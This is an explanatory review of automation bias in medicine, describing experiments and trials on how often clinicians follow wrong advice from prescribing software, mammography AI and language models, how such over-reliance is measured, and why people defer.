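# Over-reliance on AI recommendations in high-stakes medical decisions, and what explanations do to trust

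## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of checking and judging for oneself. Psychologists who studied airline cockpits named it in the 1990s. In medicine, the advice can be an alert in a prescribing program, a marked region on a scan, an estimate of how long a patient has to live, or a paragraph from a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The clinician usually makes the final decision.

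AI advice seems to help most of the time. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies, 87 of which compared people working with and without AI. Of those 87, 76 reported positive results, though mostly on short-term measures such as accuracy rather than on patient outcomes. The concern is with cases where the advice is wrong, because the clinician who has to catch the error has already seen the advice.

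### From the cockpit to the prescription

The usual definition of automation bias goes back to Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. In *Automation Bias*, they and their colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and looked for errors that arise when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental short cut, such as waiting for a warning light instead of scanning the instruments.

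Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. They make a commission error when they follow wrong advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, described an experiment that produced errors of both omission and commission. Eighty students performed a simulated flying task with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were. The aid failed to announce six events, and the students using it missed an average of 2.44 of them. Students without the aid, who had been watching the gauges, missed an average of 0.18 of the same events. On six other occasions the aid gave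 a wrong instruction. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen, and only one student followed none.

The omission result is easier to interpret than the commission result because both groups faced identical events, so general inattention can't explain the gap. This set-up doesn't allow the same comparison for commission errors, because students without an aid had no wrong instruction to follow.

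Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 students near the end of their medical degrees to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list included one drug that was plainly dangerous for that patient. Without computer checks, the students missed the danger in 49.1% of scenarios. When the checking program was running but failed to flag the drug, they made omission errors, missing the danger in 77.8% of scenarios. When the program raised false alerts about safe drugs, they made commission errors, withholding the safe drug in 64.3% of scenarios, compared with 7.4% when they had no program. The students could open a reliable drug reference with one click and had been told to double-check against it.

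The false alert and the missed danger always came in the same scenario, so a student who had just dealt with the alert may have felt that the checking was done. Real software can also fail in both ways at once, but the 77.8% omission figure may not apply to a program whose only fault is a missing alert.

People can notice conflicting information and still make a commission error. *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the patient-safety trade publication PSQH, describes a mix-up between Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, and diltiazem, a heart drug. A pharmacy staff member accepted diltiazem in the ordering system. A nurse then noticed that the dispensing cabinet's screen did not match the handwritten medication record, but followed the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a mammography experiment in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's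 suggestions were wrong.

### Trust is not reliance

Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking people how much they believe in a system. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice when making a decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people can trust a system without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it much because they have to. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload.

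Skitka's students underestimated the aid, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They still followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions. Their attitudes mattered somewhat, since students who believed more firmly in the aid's help made more errors of both kinds, but nobody could have worked out the error rate from the questionnaire.

This is a problem for the medical literature because so much of it relies on questionnaires. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 57 measured trust explicitly. Forty-one of those used self-report and 17 observed behaviour (some did both). Only six checked whether trust matched how good the system was. If a study reports that some feature of a medical AI "increased trust", it most likely means that clinicians rated the AI higher afterwards.

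Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong or that does not fit the values of the person it concerns. It can be hard to distinguish from reasonable deference. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) gives a hypothetical example. A junior doctor in a busy emergency department sees a patient with chest pain. Her department's guideline directs her to an AI system, which she believes diagnoses better than the average cardiologist. The system gives condition A a 76% likelihood, and the symptoms broadly fit A, so she treats the patient for A. But the patient has condition E, and the treatment for A is very risky for people with E.

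By the definition above, the junior doctor over-relied because she followed wrong advice. Yet if the system is usually better than she is, deferring to it may well be her best policy over a year of patients, and Holm and colleagues argue that in most such cases the doctor is not negligent. Raees and Papangelis use a stricter standard, "appropriate reliance", under which a person must tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will score well without meeting this standard. But the standard is fair only if the person has a way to tell whether the advice is right. Skitka's students could check their gauges and Lyell's could check the drug reference, so their errors are much better evidence of bias than the junior doctor's would be.

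People also reject good advice, which researchers call under-reliance, disuse or algorithm aversion. Goddard (2012), in *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, describes "errors of dismissal" and notes that clinicians routinely ignore or switch off alarms. Any remedy for over-reliance has to account for this, because making clinicians suspicious of everything the system recommends would reduce their commission errors but also lead them to reject its useful corrections.

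### Counting the right answers that become wrong

In the most direct measure of over-reliance, a person gives an answer, sees the advice, and answers again. When the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right, there are four possible outcomes.

| First answer | Advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the answer | Justified self-reliance |
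| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Justified reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the answer | Under-reliance |

The table leaves out cases where the first answer and the advice agree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that reliance can't be inferred in these cases, because the person would have given that answer anyway. A plain agreement rate ("doctors agreed with the AI 90% of the time") is therefore close to useless as a measure of bias. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) instead measures the share of right first answers that people keep when the advice is wrong, and the share of wrong first answers that they give up when the advice is right. A person who always follows the advice scores 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second.

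Overall accuracy can hide automation bias. Suppose a doctor judges 100 cases and gets 70 right. After seeing an AI's advice, she corrects 12 of her errors but abandons 7 of her right answers, so she now has 75 right. The 5-point rise in accuracy doesn't show that 12 patients gained while 7 others, whom she had first judged correctly, are now misjudged. If the corrections were for mild rashes and the new errors were for heart attacks, the advice would do more harm than good.

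Goddard found a similar pattern with real doctors. Twenty-six British general practitioners answered 20 prescribing scenarios each, 520 cases in all, with advice that was right 70% of the time. The advice raised their accuracy from 50.4% to 58.3%. It improved the decision in 13.1% of cases, and in 5.2% a doctor switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

The 5.2% is a share of all 520 cases, including the many in which no such error could happen. The advice was wrong in only 156 cases, and the doctors' initial answers were right about half the time, so wrong advice could have led a doctor to abandon a right answer in roughly 80 cases. It did so in about 27 of them, or one in three. (This assumes that the doctors' initial answers were as accurate in those 156 cases as in the rest, and that all the harmful switches followed wrong advice.) The 5.2% is more useful for estimating how much harm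 a hospital should expect from this particular system, while the one in three is a better measure of how well doctors work as a safeguard.

The three-step method can't detect omission errors, because when an alert is missing, there is no advice to switch to. Measuring those errors requires a comparison group like Skitka's or Lyell's. In the three-step method, people also answer before they see the advice. This was true of 20 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis analysed, but in many clinics the recommendation is on the screen from the start. People may well be slower to drop an answer they have already stated, in which case these experiments would underestimate the bias.

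### Weight of advice

Many medical judgements are estimates rather than yes-or-no answers. For these, psychologists use the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's chance of surviving six months at 40%, sees an algorithm's estimate of 60%, and settles on 55%. She has moved 15 of the 20 points between the two estimates, so the weight she gave the advice is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it fully.

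Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, trace the weight-of-advice measure to an experiment by Harvey and Fischer, in which people estimated numbers of infected cattle and gave other people's advice a weight of only 0.2 to 0.3. Low weights are common. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pooled 129 datasets, found that people moved an average of 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, and 48% when it suggested high quality. By contrast, the British general practitioners whom Pálfi and colleagues tested gave a cancer-risk algorithm about as much weight as their own judgement.

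Whether a weight of 0.75 is over-reliance depends on the algorithm. Researchers often use 0.5 as the benchmark because averaging two estimates gives the best accuracy when judge and adviser come from the same pool of people. An algorithm much better than the doctor deserves more than half the weight, and a poor one deserves less.

The measure is most informative when researchers hold the advice constant and change something else. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, Bruun, White and colleagues (2022) asked 283 palliative care professionals how likely each of five cancer patients was to survive two weeks. Everyone received the same advice, but half believed it came from an algorithm and half believed it came from another clinician. The label alone made the average weight higher for the supposed algorithm (0.44) than for the supposed clinician (0.31),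 even though the algorithm group had read that it was only as accurate as a doctor or nurse.

The formula divides by zero when the first estimate equals the advice, so Bruun and colleagues had to drop those cases. When the two are close, a very small change can produce a high score. A doctor who moves from 58 to 60 on advice of 60 scores a perfect 1, although no patient would notice the difference.

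### When there is no right answer to check against

To count right answers that become wrong, researchers must know which answers are right. They can calculate weight of advice without knowing this. *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates* applies it to ratings of how trustworthy a face looks, with the average rating of 199 earlier participants as the advice. A weight of 0.4 on such a question means people moved 40% of the way toward the advice, but it can't show whether they moved too far, because there is no correct rating to compare with.

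Some of the most serious medical decisions are preference-sensitive, meaning that several options are medically reasonable and the right one depends on what the patient values. An 84-year-old with failing kidneys may choose dialysis, which could lengthen her life but requires several hospital visits a week, or care aimed at comfort. Two patients with identical test results can choose differently and both be right. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that over-reliance is harder to detect, and potentially more consequential, when there is no agreed standard of correctness.

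In such a case, researchers can measure whether a patient departs from her own position. They can record her choice before she sees a recommendation and note whether she changes it afterwards, or they can ask what matters most to her and compare her final decision with that. Neither departure proves an error, since she may have learned something from the recommendation, and people are entitled to change their minds. The evidence of error is stronger if she switches to an option that conflicts with values she still says she holds. It is stronger again if patients with similar values make opposite choices because they received opposite recommendations.

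A recommendation may also come with an explanation, which is anything shown with it to convey why it was made. A heat map colours the parts of a scan that counted most towards the result, and a list of factors shows which items, such as age or a blood test, counted most. Some systems show similar past cases or a confidence score, and language models produce written reasoning. Where there is a right answer, a good explanation should help people keep more of their right first answers and give up more of their wrong ones. For the woman considering dialysis, a good explanation would have to help her see whether the recommendation fits what she cares about.

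Many patients near the end of life cannot object to decisions about their treatment, because they are unconscious or have advanced dementia. In advance care planning, people record, while they can still decide, what treatment they would want in that situation. When the time comes, a surrogate, often a spouse or an adult child, decides for them. The usual standard is substituted judgement, which means the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. Some researchers propose helping surrogates with preference predictors, systems that estimate that choice statistically. Any check for over-reliance then has to compare the decision with the patient's recorded wishes, which may be years old, too vague to settle the decision, or missing.

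## How often clinicians follow wrong AI advice

The best-known figures come from radiologists. In *Automation bias in mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 of them read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. With each image came a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was the work of a new AI product. In fact the AI was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all right, to build up the readers' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the readers graded correctly:

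| Readers | With a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience only partly protected the radiologists. Even the most experienced group misgraded more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong AI suggestion.

These drops overstate the harm from wrong advice in one respect. The higher figures come from mammograms read with a correct AI suggestion, not from unaided reading, so part of the drop comes from readers not getting good advice.

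The harm from wrong advice also depends on how often the advice is wrong. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the 40 test cases, which Sánchez considers far above the rate of systems in clinical use. The very experienced readers' accuracy fell by about 37 percentage points on those cases, which amounts to roughly 11 more misreadings per 100 cases overall. If the advice were wrong 3% of the time, there would be about 1 more per 100. This estimate assumes that rare errors would mislead readers as easily as common ones. They might mislead readers more easily, since people have little reason to keep checking a system that is nearly always right.

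Some hospital software performs much worse than Dratsch's fake AI. Hundreds of US hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

Unlike Dratsch's study, a smaller mammography study compared how readers performed with and without AI prompts. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service each read 60 examinations both ways while researchers tracked their eyes. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. These misses are omission errors, like those Skitka's students made when the aid failed to announce an event. The researchers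 deliberately included many AI errors in the test set, so the study is better evidence that readers are vulnerable to such errors than of how many cancers a screening programme would miss.

### Trained physicians and a chatbot with planted errors

A BI-RADS suggestion is a single label, whereas a language model can list possible diagnoses, the evidence for each and the next tests to order. In the summer of 2025, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested what happens when some of this advice is wrong, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Their trial appeared in the journal NEJM AI in 2026.

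The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All could consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual references. Half received the recommendations unmodified. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, the errors were clinically significant, and about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the model.

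Three physicians scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with unmodified advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis, a secondary outcome, was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6).

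The 14-point figure probably understates how much a wrong recommendation lowers physicians' scores. It appears to average over all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the other three were unaffected, the deficit on the cases with errors was about 28 points. If the physicians who never consulted ChatGPT were also unaffected, the deficit on those cases among physicians who did was closer to 40. The spread of the scores is consistent with these rough estimates. The standard deviation was 30.5 points in the group with errors and 19.7 in the other, as expected if the errors made some answers much worse and did not affect the rest.

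The physicians were free to ignore the model and had recently been taught to doubt it, which makes the result more worrying than a similar one among untrained people forced to look at the screen. But every participant had the training. It may have halved the damage or done nothing, and without an untrained group there's no way to tell. (Qazi's group has since run a trial of a behavioural nudge with 72 AI-trained physicians.)

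The trial also had no group working without AI, so the deficit, as with Dratsch's radiologists, combines harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. Other evidence suggests that bad advice causes at least some of the deficit. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice pushed their accuracy well below their unaided level.

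### Would a wrong colleague do the same damage?

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu object to describing Qazi's result as automation bias. They argue that wrong information misleads people wherever it comes from, so a trial in which all of it comes from a machine can't isolate a bias towards machines. If the planted errors had been in a specialist's letter, the physicians might have lost the same 14 points.

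In a 2021 experiment that Sánchez describes, Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The physicians' diagnostic accuracy fell to a similar extent under both labels.

*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), a news report from October, describes a newer randomized study that also supports the objection. Senior doctors who teach internal medicine rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's, and they adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whichever source they believed the advice came from. This supports the objection less strongly than Gaube's experiment does, because doctors could accept advice equally often from both sources and still be better at spotting a human's mistakes. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with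 the idea that doctors stop using their judgement when advice is labelled "AI".

In Bruun's trial, however, palliative care professionals gave more weight to a survival estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm. Clinicians may trust algorithms more to estimate probabilities than to diagnose complicated patients. That would reconcile the findings, but it is a guess.

So Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu seem to be largely right about what the trial can isolate. Qazi and colleagues measured how far wrong advice from a machine misleads physicians, and the 14 points don't measure how much more a machine misleads them than a person would. If doctors deferred to machines in particular, reminding them that the adviser is only a machine might help. But if they defer to any confident adviser, the reminder will do little, and hospitals will need the safeguards that work against a colleague's wrong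 advice, such as a second person who looks at the case afresh.

However, the objection doesn't reduce the harm, and a doctor can show automation bias without preferring machines to people. An AI's error can also spread further than a specialist's, which misleads only the doctors who consult her. A flaw in a widely used model can affect thousands of hospitals at once, and a second opinion from the same model may well repeat the error.

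### Trials where the AI gave its ordinary advice

Experiments that plant errors in an AI's advice show how wrong advice affects doctors' decisions, but not whether doctors are better off with an AI that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. To find that out, researchers have to compare doctors who receive the AI's ordinary advice with doctors who receive none.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, improved the diagnostic reasoning of 50 US physicians at the end of 2023. Half could use GPT-4 along with conventional resources such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and the other half had only the conventional resources. They had an hour for up to six difficult cases. The cases were based on real patients and had never been published, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training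 data. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. The adjusted difference was 2 points in favor of GPT-4, with a confidence interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better.

The model working alone scored 92%. Doctors would apparently have scored much higher by copying its answers than they did by using it as they saw fit, so the larger problem in this trial may have been under-reliance. But the gap may have other causes. The researchers had carefully refined the prompt for the model-only test, while the doctors wrote their own. The scoring also gave points for listing findings for and against each diagnosis, which a doctor with an hour for six cases may do less thoroughly than a language model. Goh and colleagues suggested some explanations but didn't test them.

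The doctors gave only one set of answers per case, so the trial couldn't measure how often they abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong one.

A second trial by Goh's group, which ran from November 2023 to April 2024, showed a clearer benefit. It tested 92 physicians on management decisions, such as which tests to order, which treatment to start and which risks to accept. They worked through five cases drawn from real patients, with the information given in stages. Physicians with GPT-4 performed significantly better than those with conventional resources alone, NEJM Clinician reports. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025), a press release from one of the hospitals involved, adds that they spent more time on each case and made safer decisions. The extra time is mildly reassuring, since doctors who were just copying the model's answers would probably have finished sooner.

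One possible reason the same model helps with management and not with diagnosis is that a management plan has room for additions. If the model suggests a blood test that the doctor had forgotten, she can quickly see that it's sensible and add it. If it suggests a different diagnosis from hers, she may have to work through the whole case again to judge between them. Sánchez offers a similar hypothesis for why AI has done well in mammography and colonoscopy, where the software marks a spot and the doctor can look at it.

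Later studies are mostly encouraging about the benefits of AI advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that recent studies suggest language models help more when doctors have had AI training or follow a planned way of working with the model. The researchers also saw signs of over-reliance on the copilot, which made suggestions while doctors were still talking to simulated patients. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 US physicians received the AI's opinion either before or after giving their own. The order seems to matter, since Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes experiments in which both lay people and physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first.

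The two kinds of trial can be combined in a simple sum. Let *b* be the number of points a doctor gains from right advice, compared with no advice, and *h* the number she loses from wrong advice. If the advice is wrong in a share *p* of cases, the average effect of having the AI is

(1 − *p*) × *b* − *p* × *h* = *b* − *p* × (*b* + *h*)

Qazi's comparison of right with wrong advice estimates *b* + *h* at roughly 28 points per spoiled case. It can't estimate *b* alone, because that requires a group without AI. If *b* were 7 points, the AI would help on average as long as it was wrong in fewer than a quarter of cases (7/28). If *b* were 2 points, the adjusted difference in Goh's first trial, the limit would be about 7%. Using Goh's figure this way is a loose comparison, because the doctors in that trial used ordinary advice with whatever errors it contained, and the two trials had different cases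 and doctors. Still, the calculation shows how AI could help on average despite Qazi's finding, and why a doctor's susceptibility to wrong advice matters less as the advice becomes more accurate.

### What happens with real patients

All of these experiments used test cases, so participants' mistakes could not harm patients. Doctors might be more careful with a real patient, or less careful at the end of a long shift.

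The most direct evidence from the clinic concerns an old technology, the automatic reading that many machines print on an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity). *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of recordings that the computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. A quarter is much lower than the failure rate of Dratsch's radiologists, but electrocardiograms are so common that many patients are still affected.

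A study of a virtual clinic has more recent figures but can't measure reliance. Zeltzer and colleagues compared an AI's initial recommendations with the physicians' final ones in 461 visits in the summer of 2024, for complaints such as coughs and urinary symptoms. The two agreed in 56.8% of visits. Physician reviewers rated the AI's recommendations better in 20.8% of visits, the treating physician's better in 11.3%, and the rest equal. These ratings don't show that the physicians should have deferred more. The physicians had access to the AI's recommendations but may not have looked at them (HealthDay, 2025), in which case they neither relied on the advice nor rejected it.

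Large randomized trials in routine care give the best evidence on whether patients benefit overall, because the AI's errors are real and clinicians respond as they normally would. The largest trial Sánchez reviews is MASAI, a Swedish trial in which 105,934 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by two readers, the standard method. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and cut the reading workload by 44%.

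Any automation bias among the Swedish readers is already included in those numbers. The trial also partly measures cancers lost through omission errors, because a cancer that both the software and the reader miss may be found before the next screening. There were 1.55 of these interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more with AI, so a modest increase remains possible, but MASAI shows nothing like the drop from 71% to 39% in the eye-tracking study. The two results are compatible, because the eye-tracking study looked only at cancers the AI had missed, while MASAI also counts the gains on other cancers. MASAI's results apply to one AI system in one well-run national programme, and the researchers did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

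Even a good trial result may not last if clinicians get worse at the task. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who had begun using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In colonoscopies done without the AI, they found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. This is a single study, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. If the endoscopists' skill did decline, they would be a weaker safeguard against the AI's mistakes, because they need that skill to notice what it misses.

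Most doctors now use AI, but often for tasks the trials didn't test. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, more than 80% of responding physicians used AI at work, mostly for documentation and summaries. Nearly 40% used it to summarize research and standards of care. A doctor who reads a summary instead of the guideline is unlikely to catch a mistake in the summary, and none of the experiments above planted errors in summaries of this kind.

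## Why people go along with a recommendation

The most obvious reason for accepting an AI's advice is that it saves effort. A doctor who reads an AI's summary instead of the guideline saves several minutes. But even people who try hard to judge for themselves can be pulled towards a number they have just seen, and when the advice is wrong, they often get no clear sign of it afterwards. They may also believe, sometimes correctly, that the system is more accurate than they are, or worry about how overruling it would look in court.

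### Saved effort and anchoring

Even easy checks take effort, which may be why so many of Skitka's and Lyell's students went along with the machine. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study had a time limit, so checking the model's answer to one case left less time for the others.

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1974, and it can affect people who are making an effort. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) looked for anchoring and automation bias in 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, a figure laboratories need because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Each expert judged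 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half of the images and much less accurate on the rest.

An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI (7%), an expert who had been right alone followed a wrong AI estimate across that threshold, while in 29 an expert who had been wrong alone followed a right one. The AI therefore led to slightly more harmful switches than helpful ones, even though it reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 when they had no time limit.

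Some of those 38 switches may have had nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists often disagree with each other about such images, and they probably disagree with their own earlier answers two weeks later. No group judged the images twice without the AI, so there's no way to tell how many answers would have changed anyway.

The same problem affects the weight of advice, which averaged about 0.5. The experts gave the AI much more weight when its estimate was better than their first one (0.74) than when it was worse (0.30). That suggests they could partly tell good advice from bad, but they would also have moved towards a good estimate just by looking again at an image they had badly misjudged.

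Half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. Pathologists made 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it, but their wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 otherwise. A bias can become more severe without causing more harmful switches because a switch is counted when an estimate crosses the 25% line, no matter how far past it the estimate goes. Suppose the true figure is 15%, a pathologist's first estimate is 20%, and the AI's is 60%. If she gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.3, she ends at 32%, and if she gives it 0.6, she ends at 44%. Either result counts as one harmful switch, but the error is 17 points in the first case and 29 in the second.

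The experts relied on the AI more under time pressure, giving it an average weight of 0.54 instead of 0.48. But an extra 0.06 moves an estimate by at most 6 points, even if the AI's figure is 100 points away, so it can't explain all of the 8.4-point gap in severity. With 19 cases on each side and errors that varied widely, chance could easily have produced a gap of that size, and Rosbach and colleagues did not test it for significance. They cite one earlier study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced it.

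The results for experience and confidence are firmer. Experts with more than 15 years in the field gave the AI about 0.18 less weight than those with fewer than five, which fits Dratsch's finding that experience partly protected radiologists. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimate also gave the AI slightly less weight, but those who were more confident in their estimate *with* the AI had given it more. That confidence may be a cause or an effect of following the AI, because seeing a matching number probably makes people more confident. Average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale when the AI was present. If agreement with the AI produces confidence, a doctor can't use how certain she feels to decide when to check.

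Eye tracking measures effort more directly. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* describes a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues in which readers with AI support looked longer at the abnormal areas and covered less of the breast overall. Their accuracy improved, so searching less was reasonable on the whole, but it also makes a reader more likely to miss a cancer that the software has not marked. In the article's own pilot study of chest X-rays, by contrast, readers took longer and searched more of the lungs when the software drew boxes around suspicious areas.

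### Failure to learn from outcomes

A doctor who follows a bad system for long enough ought to notice that its advice doesn't match what happens to her patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors do notice in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, with 223 participants from the online survey platform Prolific who described themselves as working doctors.

Each participant treated 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary disease, using a drug still under development. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the doctor saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. After the last patient, the doctor rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100.

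The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label, so the right rating was 50 for both groups. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% of patients recovered both with and without the drug, so the right rating was 0.

| Experiment | AI's label | Patients given the drug | Average rating | Right rating |
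|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works equally well for all | Highly sensitive | 89.3% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Drug works equally well for all | Lowly sensitive | 55.7% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug works for nobody | Highly sensitive | 78.3% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug works for nobody | Lowly sensitive | 36.8% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the doctors' own choices made the AI's labels look right. They gave the drug to 89.3% of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group recovered (0.893 × 70% + 0.107 × 20%). The same calculation gives about 48% for the "lowly sensitive" group. A doctor who noticed this difference would have concluded that the AI had sorted the patients correctly. To discover the error, she had to leave out the untreated patients and compare the treated patients in each group, who recovered equally often.

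This can't explain the second experiment, in which 70% of patients recovered whether or not the doctors treated them. The doctors had plenty of the untreated patients they needed for comparison. The average participant left about 19 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover. Yet the doctors rated the useless drug at 47.2 for this group.

Vinas and colleagues call this an illusion of causality. The doctors may have judged the drug by how often treated patients recovered, without asking how many would have recovered anyway. That would explain the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients, which were close to 70 in both experiments. The lower ratings for the other patients would then come from the label. This is a guess, since nobody asked the doctors how they arrived at their ratings.

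Doctors' trust in the AI made little difference to how much they followed its labels. At the end of the first experiment, they rated the reliability of the AI's classification 3.65 out of 5 on average. Those who gave higher ratings had not followed the labels significantly more than the others.

Vinas and colleagues concede that following the labels may have been reasonable. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, and medical training teaches them to work within established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. If they assumed that someone had validated the AI on thousands of patients, seeing 60 more gave them little reason to overrule it. This reasoning justifies their prescriptions better than their ratings of the drug, because they knew from the instructions that its effectiveness was unproven and had just seen untreated patients recover as often as treated ones.

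Like Qazi's trial, these experiments can't show a bias specifically towards machines, because no group saw the same labels from a human source. The same team ran the task with lay people in 2025, without presenting the classification as an AI's, and found similar results, so a misleading label may be enough to sway people whatever its source.

Real doctors have much more information than a label, including the patient's history and other illnesses, which should make errors easier to spot. But they rarely learn the outcome straight away and can't see what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment.

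### The argument from authority

People may also defer because they think the machine draws on more knowledge than they have. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, sets out the argument that a system that has learned from a very large body of data seems likely to be right, so clinicians may feel compelled to follow it even when other evidence supports a different conclusion.

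If people followed AI recommendations mainly because of the AI's authority, they should give the same advice more weight when it is labeled as coming from an AI. They did in Bruun's trial of survival estimates, but not in Gaube's X-ray experiment, *Do as AI say*.

In two experiments, physicians' ratings of advice did not predict how an AI label affected their diagnoses. The radiologists in Gaube's experiment rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but the label did not change their accuracy. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a later experiment with the same materials, found that physicians were more accurate when the advice carried an AI label, though they rated its quality about the same as a human radiologist's.

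Emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen seem to have given an AI almost no authority, even though time pressure and its opacity should have encouraged them to defer to it. Hildt describes a system that analysed emergency calls live and alerted the dispatcher to a likely cardiac arrest. It recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster. Yet in a randomized trial, dispatchers who received the alerts did not identify significantly more cases than those who did not.

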